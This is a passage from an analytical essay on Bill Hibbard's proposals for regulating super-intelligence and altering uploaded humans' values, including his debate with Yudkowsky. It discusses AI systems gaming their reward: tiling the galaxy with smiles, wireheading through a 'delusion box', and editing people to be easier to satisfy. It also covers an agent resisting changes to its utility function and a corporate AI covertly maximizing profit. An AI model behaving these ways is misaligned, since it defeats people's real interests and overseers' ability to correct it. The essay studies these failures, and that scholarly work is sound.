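Hibbard wrote that the overhuman is satisfied with life and has no need for improvement. Sorgner replied later in 2010 that Hibbard cites no passage for this, and that Nietzsche's overhumans would keep overcoming themselves and setting higher goals. He also reads Nietzsche's remark about an "infinite distance" between humans and overhumans as a metaphor, so it does not prove that overhumans can never exist. Sorgner has the better case about Nietzsche, since self-overcoming is prominent in Nietzsche's work.

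The two are closer on the political question. Sorgner agrees that Nietzsche's politics lead to a society of two classes, in which a few people create culture while everyone else does the practical work. Sorgner fears that a purely libertarian transhumanism could produce a similar division through genetics. Hauskeller (2010), in *Nietzsche, the Overhuman and the Posthuman*, adds that Nietzsche had only contempt for people who tried to improve the human condition, and called John Stuart Mill a "blockhead". Hibbard is right that Nietzsche offers little help to someone worried about inequality.

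Hobbes held that people are equal enough for the weakest to kill the strongest, by secret plotting or by joining with others, and that this danger gives everyone a reason to accept a common government. But a mind that could foresee every plot would have no such reason. If Hobbes was right, people would need to settle the terms of a new contract before intelligence became very unequal, while they still had something to bargain with. Sorgner prefers to let policy shift between freedom and equality as circumstances change, but after a split in intelligence the more powerful side could refuse to shift back toward equality.

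### Regulated development

Hibbard wants development to be regulated rather than banned or left completely free, an idea he takes from James Hughes, a writer on the politics of human enhancement. Hughes's version appears on a page published by the IEET, an institute concerned with the ethics of new technologies. Minds would need a licence to use abilities as dangerous as weapons or motor vehicles, and accountable democratic institutions would control even more dangerous abilities.

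Hibbard expects such rules only if the public demands them. In the 2005 essay he observes that in a democracy the public decides policy on the issues it cares about, and lobbyists usually decide the rest. He therefore calls for public education and a broad movement like those for consumer safety and the environment. He also looks for ways to connect the issue to existing political concerns. In 2008 he suggested appealing to parents' worries about the world their children will inherit. He also noted that planning for the US pension system covers 75 years, long enough for machines to take over most work.

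Governments would pay for regulated research so that it stayed ahead of outlaw projects, and would use treaties to spread the rules and the benefits. Hibbard hopes there will be time for this because a super-intelligent machine must learn about the human world through long contact with it, which would be hard to hide. That hope applies less to uploading, since an uploaded adult would start with decades of such learning.

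Libertarian transhumanists regard any such regulation as interference with their rights. Hibbard replies that almost everyone accepts the regulation of automatic weapons, artillery and nuclear weapons, and that super-intelligent machines are at least as dangerous. The analogy is imperfect because artillery has few peaceful uses, whereas a better mind helps with nearly everything. Hibbard gives a stronger reply in the paper's abstract. He accepts the liberal rule that people should have access to a technology unless they endanger others with it, and he grants that almost any technology gives its users an advantage over competitors, but he makes an exception for mental ability because he considers it the ultimate source of power. A libertarian could answer that the law should punish harmful acts, not restrict abilities, but punishment works only if the police can catch the offender, and a sufficiently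 intelligent offender could outwit them.

According to Sorgner, the philosopher Nick Bostrom gives two other reasons for leaving enhancement to individuals. People disagree widely about what would make them better, and collective decisions about improving humans have a poor record, with the eugenics movement as the main example. That record includes forced sterilization, which Hibbard himself lists as a precedent. In Hibbard's defence, his rule would apply only to people who sought extraordinary power, while the victims of sterilization had no choice. This defence is weaker if people who refuse that power lose their livelihoods to competitors who accept it.

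Enforcement across borders is even harder. In 2005 and 2008 Hibbard took comfort that the most technically advanced countries were democracies, but China, which is not one, is now among the leaders in AI. He concedes in the paper's abstract that his requirements will be difficult to enforce because there are many sovereign nations and the technology will become easier to obtain. Each government would want the others to obey the rule but could gain by breaking it. A small state could also sell unregulated uploading to rich foreigners, much as tax havens sell secrecy. The weapons treaties that Hibbard cites as precedents are only partly reassuring, because the Soviet Union joined the 1972 convention against biological weapons and then secretly ran an enormous programme to make them.

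By 2011, Hibbard was less hopeful about democratic politics. In the talk, he still expected enough political will to stop AI from taking control of all humans, but he thought politics would probably favour teaming AI with the wealthy and powerful. He called the combination of superior intelligence and corruptible human nature the greatest threat from AI. This is a serious problem for his earlier confidence that voters would approve regulation once they understood the issue, because an AI that serves the rich has more influential defenders than one that threatens everyone. His list of writings shows that he turned towards exposing such alliances. In March 2016, he listed a petition for transparent AI, and that May he wrote that he had long thought the social and political dangers of AI more serious than the technical ones.

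## Changing the values of uploaded humans, and the link to safe machines

Hibbard would allow people to become far more intelligent than any human if they let someone change their values. The condition he set in 2008 is that such a mind must value the long-term life satisfaction of all others. It applies to both machines and people, though he first developed it for machines.

### A rule made for machines

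The science fiction writer Isaac Asimov proposed three laws for robots in 1942. A robot must not harm a human, must obey humans and must protect itself, with earlier laws overriding later ones. In the 2001 column, Hibbard objects that laws are ambiguous and take judgement to apply, and he worries about a "super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes". He would instead control machines through their motives, with a mother's love as the model. A mother wants her children fed, so she doesn't look for loopholes in her duty to feed them.

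In his 2001 design, simple machines first learn to recognize happiness in faces, voices and body language. Engineers then build this learned recognition into more intelligent machines as an innate emotion, so that human happiness rewards them and unhappiness penalizes them. The machines must not value their own interests, because people could not follow their thoughts well enough to notice a conflict. A machine would enjoy being with people only when they wanted it there. Since the machines may not pursue their own happiness, Hibbard holds people responsible for the machines' happiness.

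Engineers can build a machine without self-interest, but a person already has it, and Hibbard's texts differ on how much may remain. The 2008 wording requires a mind to value others but does not forbid it to value itself. In the stricter, undated abstract, Hibbard wants such minds to value the happiness of all humans "rather than self-interest". Under that rule, the woman of 35 from the earlier examples would count her own happiness, at most, as one among eight billion, and would lose most of her own reasons for wanting the endless life she had gained. Under the looser rule she would stay recognizably human, but everyone else's safety would depend on how much weight she gave them relative to herself.

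### Adding love or replacing selfishness

In 2001 Hibbard proposed that people who upload keep their selfish emotions but also receive a stronger, built-in love for everyone. He expected constant penalties from this love to make them "unlearn" the selfish emotions.

This conflicts with his theory of mind, in which rewards and penalties change behaviour but emotions are the source of the rewards. Suppose cheating a stranger gives the woman 5 units of satisfaction, and her new love for the stranger means it also causes her 20 units of distress. She stops cheating, but she would still enjoy the money. If a larger fraud gave her 30 units of satisfaction and no more distress, she would commit it. Hibbard calls the penalties "irresistible", so the love must outweigh every possible gain, including gains that no human has had the power to seize.

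In the 2005 essay, Hibbard replaces the values themselves. The woman would wake up with her old behaviour, so he says she would be the "same person" (his quotation marks). Her new values would then reinforce new behaviour, and she would unlearn whatever conflicted with those values, such as selfishness and hatred of strangers. He adds that uploaded people will have much to learn anyway, since they may have more than two eyes and more than two hands.

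Replacing an uploaded person's values removes the temptation, but her super-intelligent mind would still have selfish habits for a while. The obvious precaution is to change her values first and enlarge her mind only once the habits are gone. Her old behaviour might also disappear faster than Hibbard suggests. In his theory people plan by imagining outcomes and judging them by their values, so she would judge her plans differently from the first day. She might change her will immediately, even if she kept her old jokes and table manners.

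Both versions require engineers to find a person's values in her brain and alter them. Hibbard admits in the paper's abstract that augmenting minds will "probably be much easier" than changing the values of augmented humans. If he is right, the dangerous technology would be available first, and a government would have to hold it back, perhaps for decades, until engineers could also change values. The problem is worst for augmentation, because an augmented person still has the biological brain that produces her old emotions.

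### Whether she would be the same person

Hibbard wrote in 2001 that human minds "will not be themselves" without their selfish and negative emotions. By 2005 he thought continuity of behaviour was enough for them to remain themselves. His earlier view is closer to how people usually judge such changes. In 1848 an explosion drove an iron bar through the head of Phineas Gage, a railway foreman. He could still speak and remember, but his friends said he was "no longer Gage" because his character had changed so much.

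A change for the better may be easier to accept. Readers of *A Christmas Carol* accept that the generous man at the end is still Scrooge. But Scrooge changes because of his own memories and regrets, whereas Hibbard's engineers would change the woman directly, whatever she thought or remembered. Whether she would still be the same person is probably a matter of degree. Her family would have good reason to say she had survived if she still loved her children and had come to love everyone else too, but they might well feel that they had lost her if her children now mattered to her no more than strangers did. This doubt is separate from the doubt about copying and would remain even if she had uploaded gradually.

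### Whether she would resist

Hibbard later proved a theorem that bears on whether a mind would accept new values. In *Model-based Utility Functions* (2012), he proves that an artificial agent that can rewrite itself will not choose to change its utility function, the rule by which it scores outcomes. The agent judges every possible rewrite by its current values, and by those values a successor with different aims cannot do better than one with the same aims. The proof assumes that the agent discounts the future at a constant rate, that its environment cannot read or alter its program, and that it rewrites itself only for a strict improvement.

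People don't fit these assumptions well. Different parts of a human brain discount at different rates, and many smokers wish they did not want cigarettes. The woman also has fewer options in the bargain than the agent has, because she cannot become super-intelligent and keep her old values. She may accept readily if she mainly wants pleasure, since she would come to enjoy other people's happiness. But she may refuse if she cares most about her family or country, because she would stop favouring them.

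Once her values had been replaced, the theorem would support Hibbard's position, because she would have no wish to change back. It gives less support to the 2001 version, because a person with both selfish emotions and built-in love might want to remove the love in a selfish moment, and she could be intelligent enough to do it.

### Whether she could consent freely

A dying woman has little choice if she must accept new values or die. Her consent can still be valid, since patients validly agree to life-saving surgery. But a surgeon who would operate only on patients who changed their religion would be exploiting them. Hibbard's condition is easier to defend than the surgeon's because it concerns a danger that the treatment itself creates. Her selfishness becomes a threat to others only once the treatment gives her enormous power.

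This defence covers only super-intelligence. Both the 2005 and 2008 versions of the bargain apply to minds above the human level, so the law could let her upload at ordinary intelligence and keep her values. This option appears in neither text, but it would make her consent much freer, because she could refuse the change and still live. Society would then need other ways to stop people who never died from accumulating wealth forever.

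Her gratitude afterwards would not show that she had chosen well. Someone whose values have changed will approve of the new ones whether the change was good or bad, as converts to a cult often do. So the consent that counts is what she gives beforehand, when she can only partly imagine what she would become.

### What the new values would be

Hibbard lets each person define well-being, because he thinks this respects freedom better than any formula. The measure is long-term life satisfaction as people themselves express it. A super-intelligent mind must therefore have a discount rate that gives the distant future heavy weight, or it would offer people quick pleasures that later made them miserable. It must also keep relearning how to recognize people and their emotions, because technology will change both.

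It must give unhappiness more weight than happiness, as parents do when they give the most attention to the child who needs it most. Suppose happiness runs from 0 to 10 and each point below 5 counts double. Helping someone rise from 1 to 2 is then worth twice as much as helping someone rise from 9 to 10. Hibbard also wants this weighting to prevent a majority from profiting by oppressing a minority.

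Maximizing the average happiness of living people could give a mind a reason to let unhappy people die. If three people have happiness scores of 9, 9 and 1, the average is 6.3. If the third person dies, the survivors average 9. Hibbard avoids this by counting the dead as maximally unhappy. The dead person then scores 0, and the death lowers the average to 6.

In 2008 he says that super-intelligent minds would then always see death as something to avoid. They would, but they would still accept a death if preventing it lowered other people's happiness enough. If keeping the third person alive reduced each of the others from 9 to 8.4, the average would be 5.9, and the mind would prefer the death. With extra weight on unhappiness, the others would have to lose more happiness before this happened, but it could still happen.

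The rule for the dead also conflicts with a principle Hibbard adopted in 2005 from the philosopher John Rawls, that machines should try to make the least happy people happier. If the dead count as maximally unhappy, they are always the least happy, and nobody can help them. The 2008 rule of extra weight avoids this problem. Hibbard did recognize in 2005 that people who could not be consoled might take up all of a machine's attention, which is a related problem. He hoped super-intelligence would find a way to console everyone.

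In an email of 7 June 2006, Hibbard recommended averaging for combining many people's happiness without giving a machine a reason to increase the population. Averaging only partly achieves this, because the machine would still have a reason to create people happier than the current average. For example, adding a fourth person with a score of 9 to the original three raises the average from 6.3 to 7.

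Finally, a mind may take more computing resources only if it predicts that the resulting gain in accuracy will make others happier overall. The rule makes sense for a machine, which might otherwise improve its predictions by seizing resources that people need. But it is a heavy restriction on an uploaded person, who may have wanted a larger mind to understand mathematics or enjoy music. She would also have to judge each expansion using her existing model of the world, and errors in that model might be why she needed to expand.

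### The dispute over smiling faces

In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a research fellow at the Singularity Institute, used Hibbard's 2001 design as an example of technical failure. He argued that a machine rewarded by smiling faces and powerful enough to rearrange matter might fill the galaxy with microscopic pictures of them. The two men had been arguing about this since at least May 2003, when Hibbard answered an early version of the argument in which the machine made quintillions of tiny mannequins.

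Hibbard replied in 2005 that the objection assumes people can recognize human happiness better than super-intelligent machines can, which he called absurd. After reading a draft of Yudkowsky's chapter in 2006, he added that the example is contradictory, because the machine is intelligent enough to control a galaxy but cannot tell a drawing from a face. In an email of 5 June, he also pointed out that he had changed the design. In the 2004 version he quotes there, one set of learning processes recognizes humans and their happiness, and is rewarded when people agree with it. A second set learns how to act, and is rewarded by the happiness that the first set recognizes.

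Yudkowsky's answer starts from an often-told and possibly apocryphal story about the US Army. A neural network seemed to have learned to pick out photographs of camouflaged tanks, but it had learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones, because the weather differed between the two sets of pictures. On 6 June he argued that a network the size of a galaxy would have made the same mistake. A young machine, he said, could not make microscopic faces, so nobody would correct it for counting them as smiles. By the time it could make them, people's frowns would be far too few to matter.

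On 12 June, Yudkowsky clarified that a super-intelligent machine could easily tell a drawing from a smiling person but might still put them in the same category. Suppose its training examples are three human smiles, labelled good, and various dogs, cats and boats, labelled bad. The rules "human smiles are good" and "anything shaped like a smile is good" both fit every example, so the machine could not learn which one its trainers meant just by being more intelligent. He thought the 2004 design moved the problem, because the machine might build microscopic speakers that chirp their agreement.

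On 15 June Hibbard replied that people agree closely about what counts as a human, and that a sufficiently intelligent mind would learn to agree with them if agreement were its reward. Another member of the mailing list objected that the machine could leave everyone's pleasure centres switched on. Hibbard answered that most people would not recognize this as life satisfaction. He said they look for friends, love, meaningful work and good conversation, and that the machine would learn to look for the same things.

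Hibbard was right that a capable machine can learn human categories, and current AI systems handle most of them well. But Yudkowsky's objection still holds if what a machine learns differs from what it is rewarded for. A machine might learn exactly what people mean by happiness and still pursue the reward signal that stands for it.

### What Hibbard conceded in 2012

In his 2012 note on the column, Hibbard concedes a different error. He writes that a machine that maximizes life satisfaction will modify humans so that they are easier to satisfy, and he considers the argument about smiling faces moot. The error he admits is harder to repair than the one he had denied, because recognizing satisfaction more accurately doesn't help. If the machine removed a frustrated novelist's wish to write, she might be truly satisfied for life, and everyone might agree that she was.

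The note quotes the 2008 social contract as the idea that contains the error, so the concession applies to the condition for people as well as the design for machines. An uploaded woman who met the condition perfectly would have the same reason as the machines to make others easier to please, and other uploaded people would be the easiest to alter because their minds would already be software. If she valued only her friends' satisfaction, she would have no reason to hesitate before editing them. The 2001 version might be safer in this respect because she would keep her human emotions and might be horrified at the idea.

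### Basing values on a model of the world

From 2012 onwards, Hibbard wrote about two ways a machine could satisfy its values without doing what people wanted. One is self-delusion, in which the machine tampers with its own observations. Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau had imagined an agent with a "delusion box" that lets it observe whatever it likes. If the agent values only observed reward, it will set the box to show the maximum reward and ignore the world. Researchers call this wireheading, after rats that neglected food to stimulate the pleasure centres of their brains.

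Hibbard's solution in *Model-based Utility Functions* comes from thinking about his dogs. He can't see them, but he believes they are resting happily in the kitchen. He cares about the dogs as his mental model represents them, so he doesn't want to be deceived about them. An agent could likewise learn a model of the world from its observations and actions, then compute utility from the state of that model.

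In one of his examples, the agent earns a point whenever it correctly predicts an observable variable that may change at random every fourth step. If it keeps watching, it is sure of three steps in four and guesses the other, for an average of 0.875. If it uses the box, it loses track of the variable and averages 0.5, so it leaves the box alone. Hibbard gives two such examples but no general proof, and he notes that the incentive to keep watching disappears in a world the agent can already predict perfectly. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) includes a counterexample in which a utility function based on the agent's inner state directly favours self-delusion. Hibbard responded that his functions are different in spirit from that one.

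An uploaded human could probably have values of this kind, since people already care about things they cannot see. The woman's mind would already contain a rich model of other people, which a new machine has to learn. But engineers design a machine's utility function to match parts of its model. In her case, they would have to discover which neural connections represented other people's satisfaction. The need for such values would also be greater, because a person living as software might find it very easy to switch on her own pleasure centres.

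An accurate model doesn't prevent the error of 2012, since a machine that had altered people to be content would correctly observe that they were content. Hibbard's remedy in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) is a utility function that evaluates the world at one time using people's values from another time. The novelist's values from before the change would then count, and by those values she would object to losing her wish to write. For uploaded people, it is unclear which values to use, because some people's selfishness will influence the machine forever if their values from before uploading count, but if their later values count, whoever changed those values has influenced the machine's evaluation.

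### From required values to transparency

In the same book Hibbard admits that his design for AI is "collectivist and intrusive" and does not suit his somewhat libertarian instincts. He accepts it because he thinks competition among powerful AI systems would be dangerous. He also imagines a company called Omniscience that supplies everyone with an electronic companion. Its central computer learns a model of society so complex that the chief executive gives up on understanding the model and tells the computer to maximize profits. Customers have no way of knowing about this instruction. Hibbard argues that developers of advanced AI represent the interests of all future humans and should therefore be open about what they are doing.

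Hibbard returned to this concern repeatedly in his writings. In October 2015 he published an article calling for more transparent AI development, and he followed it with the petition of March 2016. Critics of the petition said that open-source AI would teach malicious or careless people to build dangerous systems, and he posted a response within a week. In February 2017 he asked that the Asilomar principles, a set of guidelines for AI research, include transparency about the purpose and means of advanced AI. The critics' objection is strong against publishing a system's full code, but much weaker against making a company disclose what it has instructed its system to maximize, because that disclosure would help customers more than malicious builders.

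Hibbard wrote much less about augmented humans in his later work. None of the eleven chapters of *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* is about uploading or augmentation. The closest topics are the evolution of humanity's values and a future in which unequal wealth becomes unequal intelligence. The titles of his later pieces on transparency also refer to AI rather than enhanced people.

His condition for people would still need some form of transparency, because a selfish applicant could act lovingly until she had her new mind. A company can publish its machine's goals without harming the machine, but a person whose values were open to inspection would lose her mental privacy. Inspectors could instead check that each clinic changed people's values as the law required before enlarging their minds. That would keep most of their thoughts private, provided the inspectors could trust the procedure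 to work on every brain.
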